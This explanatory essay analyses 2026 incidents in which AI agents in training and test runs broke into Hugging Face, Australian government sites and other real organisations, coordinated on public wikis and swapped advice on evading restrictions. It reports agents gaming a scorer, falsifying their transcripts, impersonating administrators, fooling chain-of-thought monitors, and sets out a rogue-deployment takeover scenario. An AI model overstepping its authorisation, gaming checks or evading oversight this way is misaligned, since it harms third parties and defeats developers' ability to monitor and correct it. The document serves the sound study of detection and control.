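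The connection came from a separate investigation at OpenAI, which began with the internal alert of 19 July. Responders found that the agents had been keeping files in somebody else's account on an outside storage service. The files included credentials for Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in.

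Hugging Face then reported that the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of the server that ran OpenAI's package repository had also appeared in its investigation.

Each match had another possible explanation. Hugging Face had been replacing credentials as a precaution, so a cancelled credential did not prove that an intruder had used it. The password for the storage account had been exposed on the internet, so more than one intruder could have found it. The hostname was harder to explain, but somebody who had broken into OpenAI might then have attacked Hugging Face from there. All three were very unlikely to match by coincidence, so the companies could be confident that they were investigating the same incident.

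That still left the possibility of a human hacker inside OpenAI. Only OpenAI could rule this out, because it had the agents' commands and written reasoning and could see which test each agent was working on. The matches connected the two investigations, and OpenAI identified the culprit from its records.

The length of the identification lag depends on where the count starts:

| Counting from | Date | Days until 20 July |
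|---|---|---|
| First action that Hugging Face recovered | 9 July | 11 |
| First access to Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 9 |
| Last recorded action, when Hugging Face had contained the intrusion | 13 July | 7 |
| Hugging Face's public disclosure | 16 July | 4 |

Hugging Face was safe after containment, but the next seven days still mattered because it could not switch off the agents. It had closed the way in, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines, which are the usual repairs after a break-in. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the remedies for exposed credentials are also the same when AI is involved. The agents kept running at OpenAI until 19 July, when they took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. If the companies had compared records on 14 July, OpenAI might have stopped the runs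 before that happened.

They might have done so by 17 July, when the two companies were already in contact. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the hostname. If Hugging Face's investigators had it by then, they could have asked OpenAI what the server was. But investigators who found an OpenAI hostname in the records of a break-in would first suspect that OpenAI was another victim, and a worried message from OpenAI would fit that explanation.

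### How long ordinary intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures from the break-ins it investigates. The usual measure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects it. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations from 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The victim found the first evidence in 52% of cases. Outsiders such as the police or a security company told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did so in the other 14%.

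Hugging Face's dwell time was two and a half days, much shorter than the 14-day median in Mandiant's report. Dwell time ends when somebody notices the intrusion, even if nobody yet knows who was responsible. Hugging Face also did better than the median victim that found the intrusion itself. According to longform.social, Mandiant's median was nine days for those victims and 25 for victims told by an outsider.

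The comparison is limited because an intruder that acts five times a minute gives the victim many more chances to notice it than one that logs in twice a week. Mandiant's figures also leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the median for all intrusions could be much longer.

Hugging Face's figure of two and a half days covers only the July intrusion. OpenAI later found that on 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run had used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository and run a small web relay on the platform. Those credentials were valid, so the activity could easily have looked like a customer's.

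Dwell times also vary widely around the 14-day median. For espionage, and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities, the median was 122 days. These intruders try to stay hidden for as long as possible. If a rogue AI also wanted lasting access and could work as quietly, the 14-day median would be a poor guide to how long it would go unnoticed.

Such a delay also destroys evidence. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, while one type of malware had gone undetected for nearly 400 days. A victim that kept 90 days of logs and discovered an intrusion after 122 days would have lost the first month of records, including those showing how the intruder got in. It might still remove the intruder, but it would have much less evidence to compare with a developer's records.

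Victims would probably also learn of the intrusion from different sources. Attackers announce themselves mainly when they want a ransom. Mandiant found that victims learned of the break-in from the attacker in 44% of ransomware cases. An agent looking for test answers has nothing to gain by making contact, so its victims would have to notice the intrusion themselves or hear about it from someone else. The agents had also used accounts on other services, and Forlini reports that OpenAI planned to notify those services' owners itself.

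### What a victim needs from the developer

The sceptic can fairly count this incident as a success for detection. A company with good security noticed the intrusion and ended it over a long weekend. Within three more days it had worked out that an AI was responsible and announced this publicly. Four days after that, everyone involved knew whose AI it was. Although the agents were among the most capable available and attacked on a Saturday, the incident lasted less than two weeks for the victim.

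Hugging Face might also have traced the intrusion to OpenAI even if OpenAI hadn't called. It knew the storage account and the hostname and had hired forensic specialists, and the police could have asked the storage service who was using the account. Stoll, working at Berkeley, followed a similar trail through telephone companies to find his intruder, although it took him nearly a year.

Hugging Face works with AI every day, so its staff thought of an AI agent at once and had the equipment to analyse one. Even so, they suspected the wrong kind of culprit until OpenAI called. Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries a Reuters report, says that OpenAI did not notice the breach until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had heard about it. (OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not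 list them.) If a victim had asked OpenAI on 14 July whether its agents were responsible, OpenAI might have said no and believed it.

The match also depended on OpenAI being willing to disclose what it found. It told Hugging Face the day it found the evidence and the public the next day, even though Reuters reported that it was preparing for a possible stock market listing, which gave it reason to avoid the publicity. Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI, which may have helped because it would have made silence risky. A developer that knew its victim had no such evidence could cancel the credentials, fix the sandbox and say nothing, leaving the victim to keep looking for a criminal.

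With some rogue AIs, no developer could help the victim. One of Hugging Face's early guesses was an open model. The company that trained such a model would have no logs of what a particular copy had done, so the victim would have to find whoever was running it. If a rogue agent had rented the computer under a false name, investigators would trace the intrusion to a customer who didn't exist, and would naturally take that customer for a careful criminal.

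## Incidents found only by looking back

Hugging Face at least knew it had an intruder. After OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that the intruder was its own, laboratories began rereading old logs and volunteers began searching the public internet. Both found rogue agents that had been active weeks or months earlier. Some had gone unnoticed, and people had treated others as ordinary nuisances.

### The German wiki

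DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, is the source for what happened to the site in 2026. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit.

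*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the report's main dates. Agents posted test links on the practice page of an old wiki on 11 May and began leaving lists of links on another, DseWiki, on 24 May. A moderator noticed the lists on 2 June and removed them as spam.

Two weeks later, from 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits to the site in a week. They seem to have been answering research questions against a time limit, and they left each other answers. They also swapped advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. On 19 June the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages and started making backup copies. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July. Press accounts put the total between 15,000 and 18,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed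 ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the agents used 3,700 different names.

The moderator took nine days to notice the posts, on a site that almost nobody used. The median company in Mandiant's figures takes longer to notice a break-in. But noticing the posts didn't reveal what they were, because spam was a very good explanation. The first posts were lists of links, as wiki spam usually is.

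The later posts fitted it less well. The posters called each other agents and discussed obscure statistics, and about half had names suggesting a connection to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone who read a few dozen of the posts with an open mind would have had good reason to suspect AI agents. But a moderator facing thousands of unwanted pages only has to read enough of each to see that it doesn't belong. The remedy is the same whoever wrote the page, so the moderator has no need to find out.

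### How the researchers came to look

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted Von Arx and Byrd to search the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents, and they found the posts in late August. They had asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of software might let an agent write to the web when it was only supposed to read it. Its list included old wikis. The moderator had seen the same pages months earlier, but the researchers were already looking for signs of AI agents.

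Their evidence that the agents belonged to OpenAI was circumstantial, and some of it was weak. Anybody could have chosen the account name "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The questions resembled those that AI companies use to train and test models, which narrowed the possible owners to organisations that do such work.

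Visits to the wiki were better evidence. Public server logs recorded visitors whom the researchers linked to OpenAI, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for OpenAI's staff to keep returning to a dormant German programming site. Accounts of the timing differ. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the posting stopped abruptly after such visits, and that the researchers inferred OpenAI had found its agents and shut them down. The Reuters story *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) mentions repeated visits after the episode. If the visits came only afterwards, the agents may have stopped because their training run ended.

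OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters published the story, so nobody now disputes that the agents were OpenAI's. It is still unclear when OpenAI found out. Reuters' sources said that officials at the company had learned of it "weeks ago", and OpenAI gave no date. If OpenAI's staff did stop the agents on 22 June, they identified the agents 29 days after the first post on DseWiki and 74 days before the public found out. They would also have known about one unauthorised message board five days before OpenAI's on-call engineers found agents using another and let the run continue.

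### More sites within a week

Publication of the first report made the next discoveries much easier. Five days later, on 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six sets of investigators in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Many of the investigators had taken strings of text from the German wiki and looked for identical ones posted elsewhere at about the same time. Others matched usernames or searched for the same odd questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

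Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI had counted 18 new sites, and Von Arx's group had credible reports of 23. Reuters couldn't verify each claim, but every investigator it spoke to reported more than ten. Von Arx cautioned that all the estimates were incomplete: "We have no idea how much is out there." A day later, volunteers were still finding more, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

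Most of the sites were obscure. One was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher in Massachusetts had set up in 2008, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. Investigators also found traces of agents on link-shortening services run by Vanderbilt and the University of Toronto. Fortune (2026) reports that a public statistics page at Vanderbilt showed agents requesting a single campus news link tens of thousands of times. Vanderbilt didn't answer Reuters' questions, so it isn't clear whether anyone there had wondered about the number.

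### Why OpenAI had said nothing

OpenAI explained that the wiki incident was of a different kind from the one at Hugging Face. According to SiliconANGLE, the company regarded the wiki posts as another instance of misalignment, meaning a model failing to follow human intentions, which it had already described in research on its coding agents and in safety notes for GPT-5.6. At Hugging Face, the models had compromised another company's infrastructure, and OpenAI handled that as a conventional security incident and disclosed it the next day. OpenAI also said that the industry had no standard for disclosing misalignment, and promised a framework, which it published later in September.

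The distinction isn't unreasonable. The harm at DseWiki was mostly a few hours of somebody's time, and even Reuters called the wider activity closer to spam than to hacking. (There was some dispute about this. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, thought that the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking, and OpenAI disagreed.)

Critics answered that a company shouldn't be the only judge of which failures count. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events, and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits". Representative Pat Ryan said he and a colleague had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask about similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

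OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when the report arrived. EU law gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. If the wiki incident counted as serious and OpenAI knew about it on 22 June, the deadline was 7 July.

I'd add a different objection to OpenAI's categories, which sort incidents by the damage done.

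The agents on the wiki had bypassed their restrictions, coordinated in secret and worked against a person trying to stop them. OpenAI's other agents did all of these things on the way to Hugging Face. With a public notice in late June, other site owners and OpenAI's own engineers would have known what to look for.

The evidence had been on public websites for three months, but apart from a moderator deleting spam, nobody is known to have read it. Willison found a cover-up hard to believe because the evidence was already public.

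### Notices to more than 100 organisations

OpenAI then reviewed its own records. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. It sends a notice when a model bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services, and it says it errs on the side of notifying. The cases range from the use of exposed credentials to "agent spam", OpenAI's term for agents' posts on other people's websites. A notice doesn't necessarily mean an agent saw anything private.

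OpenAI has not published how many of the recipients had noticed something themselves, though that figure would be very useful. Hugging Face and DseWiki's moderator had. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said on 9 September that OpenAI still hadn't contacted him. In other cases there may have been little to notice, because a website that hands over a page it should have withheld logs an ordinary successful request.

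The best-documented notices went to four Australian government bodies. OpenAI's models had accessed their websites without authorisation in June, in one case while researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI says the models saw no individual patient, medical or crime records. The company's review found the activity in mid-August, and it notified the agencies between 10 and 24 September. Better monitoring could have shortened the roughly eight weeks between the 18 June intrusion and its discovery, but not the nearly four weeks OpenAI then took to send the first notice.

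OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of logs (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), working backwards month by month. The search uses roughly 7,000 processors and costs more than half a million dollars a day. AI reviewers narrow the results in three passes, and people then examine what is left. After a month OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face incident, but it expected to send more notices. It also expected the review to take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

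A second figure comes from a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The number came from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure also cannot be compared with the 100 notices, since one incident can affect several organisations and another none.

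### Anthropic's search of its transcripts

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three intrusions into real organisations, the earliest dating from April.

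All three happened during exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Four separate runs did this, and they reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
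- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one belonging to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that company to get further into its systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

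Anthropic contacted the three affected organisations on 27 July and reached two of them. Neither had detected anything. Two is a very small sample, but the intrusions were real and used basic techniques.

PyPI's security systems detected the malicious package and removed it after about an hour, quicker than any person in these cases. As far as anyone has reported, the removal didn't lead to an investigation of who had uploaded the package. Malicious packages are common enough that PyPI removes them automatically, which doesn't require finding out whether the author was a criminal or an AI taking a test.

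Anthropic could have found the intrusions earlier, since it had the transcripts. But it later admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. The three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the runs (an illustrative figure), they would have had about a 6% chance of seeing at least one of the six.

The July search also missed a case. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, the outside evaluator. The runs included a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The intrusion had gone unidentified for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet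 access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Anthropic also revised its first explanation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had believed that everything it attacked was simulated. Anthropic based this largely on Claude's written reasoning, but later experiments cast doubt on it. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real didn't change the model's behaviour much, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

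The same reasoning can mislead an AI that reads transcripts. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's chain of thought, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The wider search was less exposed to this error because its first pass looked for internet addresses rather than bad intentions, and it did find the Mythos 5 case. Still, the finding of "no others as serious" depends partly on Claude's judgement of what other Claude models had done.

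### Two cases found by testing organisations

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) detected its incident while the test was still running, but had to look back to learn what the agents had done. The test began on 25 July, and the institute shut it down on 28 July after noticing the unusual data transfers. UK AISI says investigators then reviewed 122 runs and, across ten of them, found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

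OpenAI (2026) says that two of the 19 actions involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. Anthropic has said that Mythos 5 was among the models responsible. The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools, so outside traffic alone would not have revealed the incident. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August, six days after the institute discovered it.

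Irregular also found that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted Irregular to the Claude incidents. The timing suggests that Anthropic's search led to the discovery of the OpenAI incident. OpenAI says that Irregular has reported related incidents involving other laboratories.

| Case | Date of the act | Discovery | Found by | Earlier explanation | Made public |
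|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | From 24 May | Late August; possibly 22 June inside OpenAI | Outside researchers | Spam | 4 September |
| Australian government sites | June | Mid-August | OpenAI's log review | None reported | September |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | Anthropic, preparing files for METR | None reported | After 31 August |
| Three other Claude intrusions | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic's transcript review | Probably routine malware, in the PyPI case | 30 July |
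| AI Security Institute test | 25–28 July | 28 July | The institute's security team | None reported | 4 August |
| OpenAI model in Irregular's test | Not published | By 29 July | Irregular | None reported | 4 August |

The delay between a laboratory learning of an incident and the public learning of it varied as much as the delay in discovery. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident after one day. The first three Claude intrusions became public six days after Anthropic identified them, and the two cases at testing organisations became public after about a week. The wiki incident took at least several weeks to become public, and did so only because outsiders published it. The quick disclosures all concerned events that the companies or the institute regarded as security incidents, for which they had procedures. Until September, OpenAI had no such procedure for what it called misalignment,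 so the way an incident was labelled partly determined when outsiders learned of it.

### What a search depends on

All of these searches used records that somebody had kept. DseWiki's edits and server logs were public, so outsiders could date the posts and see where they came from without asking OpenAI. The laboratories had their agents' transcripts. Many victims delete their own records after 90 days, so a company that Claude broke into in January might have had no records left by August to check the laboratory's account against.

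The searchers also needed to know what to look for, and they had learned from Hugging Face to look for agents that reached the internet during tests when they shouldn't have. Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, and the volunteers searched for text they had already seen on the German wiki. These are good ways to find more cases of the same kind, but an agent that worked alone and left no messages would have given the volunteers nothing to match. The known cases therefore lean towards talkative or careless agents, and are much weaker evidence of how many quiet ones there were.

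Whoever finds an incident must also be willing to publish it. The wiki researchers released their data with their report and declined to show OpenAI the report beforehand. According to Nolan, OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet about the wiki. The company denied that its lawyers had done so.

Outside reviewers depend on the laboratory for access. OpenAI limited its first outside review of the Hugging Face breach to roughly the week of the intrusion and gave the reviewers a few days in its offices. Krueger told Nolan that such groups have to stay on good terms with a company to keep working there. Anthropic's later agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic found the January intrusion while preparing for that review, before METR had begun.

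## How clumsy early systems are, and for how long

Sceptics rely most heavily on the claim that early rogue AIs will be clumsy. An AI can be clumsy in either or both of two ways. It can act clumsily, by failing repeatedly, crashing machines or generating so much activity that something breaks. It can also be bad at hiding what it has done. A burglar who wears gloves but tries every window in the street is clumsy only in the first way. Clumsy actions make it more likely that somebody notices a problem, while poor concealment helps investigators work out the cause.

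The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 provide the best evidence on how clumsy early systems are and how long they stay that way, because outside researchers saw what the agents did and what they wrote while doing it.

### How the outside investigation worked

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought, and a copy of the agents' main message board. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

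Three people could not read all this, since many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. This was an awkward choice because GPT-5.6 Sol had also carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

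OpenAI also limited the investigation. It chose a period that ended on 13 July, so the investigators did not study how agents took over OpenAI's own research cluster six days later. Nobody could run new experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR's accounts of what the agents did are well supported, but its claims that they rarely or never did something are weaker, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have missed cases.

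### Clumsy agents that succeeded

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work alone. METR counted about 1,200 that used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack grew out of a mistaken belief about how the agents would be scored. In Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra* (2026), Cotra, one of the METR investigators, explains that the agents took only four hours on the board to find and confirm a way to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. They could have submitted those answers and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not reached the answer in the intended way. They spent the next several days trying to fool this scorer, although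 OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

This changes the usual account of their motive. Early reports had the agents breaking into Hugging Face to steal answers, but METR found that most of them mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, about 60 had this as their main reason, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for other agents' attempts. (An AI did the sorting, and METR did not have time to check it closely.)

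The agents also made many smaller blunders. Several ended their own runs early with risky experiments. One wrongly predicted the next wave of machine restarts from very little data. Another announced a high-stakes plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. Agents had also crashed OpenAI's package repository a few days earlier. METR gives no overall failure rate, but most of the actions that Hugging Face recovered achieved nothing.

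Even so, the agents got into systems belonging to Hugging Face and to a customer of the cloud company Modal, as well as OpenAI's own. Their numbers help to explain how. Suppose that each of 700 agents has only a 0.5% chance of finding a way in, and that they work independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.995<sup>700</sup> ≈ 97%

The real agents also benefited from working together. Early on 11 July, one agent found a flaw in Hugging Face's systems and told the others. That day, the share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

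Using many mediocre agents makes a break-in more likely, but it also makes the attack harder to keep secret. If each of the 700 agents had a 0.5% chance of making a slip that gave the attack away, there would be a 97% chance of at least one slip. This gives the sceptics some support, but a slip matters only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's responders had found agents exchanging messages in June, and the run had continued.

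### Whether the agents could have hidden

The agents reasoned openly about what they were authorized to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's infrastructure). Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Agents also gave themselves names and mostly kept to them, so the investigators could trace nearly every message to its writer. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures, which prove who wrote a message. At least 19 agents did this, sending 429 signed messages in total. The signatures helped agents decide whose instructions to trust, but they would also have made messages easier for any investigator to trace.

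METR found little sign that the agents were trying to hide from people, so we can't conclude that they were incapable of it. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding human attention. Some agents also tried to falsify their own records, but this effort was aimed at the automated scorer. They failed to change earlier entries, though METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small, obvious tests. The agents showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, although anyone with a full transcript could read those too. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, so training gave the models no reason to consider who reads them.

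The agents put their effort into hiding from the check they thought would decide their score. This only partly fits Goertzel's sordid stumble, because they had learned to fake good behaviour for that check while misbehaving where people could see. Their openness is also better evidence of their aims than of their abilities, since an agent that could hide from people but saw no need to would have left much the same transcripts as one that couldn't.

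One way to find out would be to run the same model again with a reason to hide from people. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine whether the models would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators in this case had only the transcripts.

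Agents in other incidents did deceive people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how agents on the German wiki made some edits under a name that imitated an administrator's, and how agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test invented human identities to use on real people. People could help or hinder the agents in those cases, whereas the agents in the ExploitGym runs believed that an automated scorer could.

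METR searched its transcripts for any of the 1,200 agents that considered reporting the others to a human. It found between three and six, none of which went through with it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it, but did not alert OpenAI.

Even obvious tampering can take time to find. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the investigators discovered the efforts to manipulate transcripts only on their second-to-last day. They already knew that the agents had misbehaved, had the transcripts and were using AI to search them. An engineer responding to a routine alert would have none of these advantages.

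### What a list of detected incidents can show

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases, compiled before the July attack, in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 24 from public documents, mostly Anthropic's reports on its own models, and 18 from its own tests. Companies shared the other two anonymously. In 25 cases, the agent exceeded its task and was deceptive about it. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agents never effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 cases if companies applied it.

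That conclusion is sound for the 44, but it can't be extended to undetected incidents. An agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in a list of documented incidents, however common such agents were.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories catch 90% of clumsy incidents and 1% of well-hidden ones. If there have been 50 clumsy incidents and no hidden ones, they will catch about 45 clumsy incidents. If there have been 50 of each, they will still catch about 45 clumsy ones, and there is a 60% chance (0.99<sup>50</sup>) that they will catch no hidden ones. Finding no hidden incidents is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely if none exist as if half of all incidents were hidden, which makes it weak evidence that none exist.

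Near misses are more informative, because if some agents were hiding well, others would probably hide almost well enough and get caught. METR applies this argument to July. It saw small tests of falsified records but nothing between those and a successful cover-up, so it thinks a successful cover-up is unlikely. The argument is reasonable, but it also means that near misses should worry people when they start to appear. Cotra writes that the investigators had not seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up misbehaviour before the July incident.

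The list is also a tiny selection of what laboratories have detected. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those that seemed most interesting. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents*, relaying a report by Axios, says the two companies and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Many were not public, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the laboratories.

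Counts of incidents reported by ordinary users have a different bias. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports on the Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the British government that collects incidents people describe on the social network X. The observatory recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Agents may have misbehaved more in July, but people may also have used more agents, or posted more because rogue agents were in the news.

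In one of the Observatory's cases, an Australian's personal agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class so that its user could have the place. The user found out and reported it. The stranger would have seen only a lost place, and would probably have blamed the booking system.

### Whether July was the last clear warning

Cotra worries that the clumsy period could end within months, because AI behavior has changed so quickly. Six months before the July attack, in a typical publicly known case of cheating, one agent altered the tests it had to pass. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days, and some passed their work on to others when their runs were about to end. Cotra says this "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" from the earlier cases to a full AI takeover.

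In an explanation added to the essay two days later, Cotra wrote that another jump of the same size in cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, a group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company without the company's knowledge. Cotra expected leading models to be capable of this within about six months. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models, and it would gain influence as the company handed more of its work to AI. The July agents were not trying hard to be sneaky, but Cotra thinks they easily could have been if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Later groups might try to fool investigators, and then there might be no other warning this clear before it is too late.

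The weakest step is the estimate that July was halfway to a takeover. Nobody has a scale for measuring this, and Cotra offers the figure as a feeling. The July agents were also in unusual conditions. The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible, OpenAI had trained its agents to be very persistent, and the agents could all reach the same package repository. The Free Press Journal reports that some OpenAI staff see the episode as a one-off. But the agents on the German wiki coordinated in much the same way, and they were not taking a hacking test.

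Cotra's claim about warnings has been only partly tested, since the six months run until the end of February 2027. OpenAI's monitors caught another model reaching the internet in September, so laboratories were still seeing clumsy escapes after the essay appeared. A quiet few months would not be strong evidence against the claim, because if a rogue deployment had already succeeded, there might be nothing to report.

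The main evidence for a longer clumsy period is earlier work by METR. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The study found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a priority. The agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. The July agents showed the same weakness when they misjudged the scorer for days.

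METR also found that the most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. An agent that has to plan its deception in writing can't easily hide it from someone reading the plan. Access to this written reasoning matters more than the strength of the monitors. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the deception almost immediately.

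The clumsy period could therefore end suddenly if models learned to plan without writing the plan down, or to write reasoning that conceals it. There are signs of movement in that direction. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its Opus 4 model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, even when told to try. In 2026 OpenAI said that its newer models had gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. This doesn't show that they can deceive successfully, and the two companies were describing different models, but it does make Anthropic's earlier claim less reassuring.

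Measurements of how often models misbehave don't show how well they can hide it. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in tests where it could not otherwise complete the task. If a later model scored 0.5%, it might be better behaved, or just better at recognising tests or hiding its attempts. Researchers could learn more by telling each new model to hide something and recording how often monitors found it, since that measures the model's ability whether or not it would hide anything on its own. Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 was of this kind.

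### Whether harm or concealment comes first

How useful the clumsy period is depends on whether AI systems become good at concealment before, after or at about the same time as they become able to do serious harm.

If AI systems can do serious damage before they can conceal it, there will be damaging incidents, but investigators will usually be able to work out what happened. Sceptics expect this outcome, in which people would learn from incidents that had already harmed someone. If the ability to conceal comes first, systems will go through a stage in which they could hide small misdeeds that hardly anyone would look into anyway, and the first misdeed to get serious attention may already be a disaster. If the two abilities arrive together, people will get a few warnings and have little time to act on them. Cotra's argument is closest to this last case.

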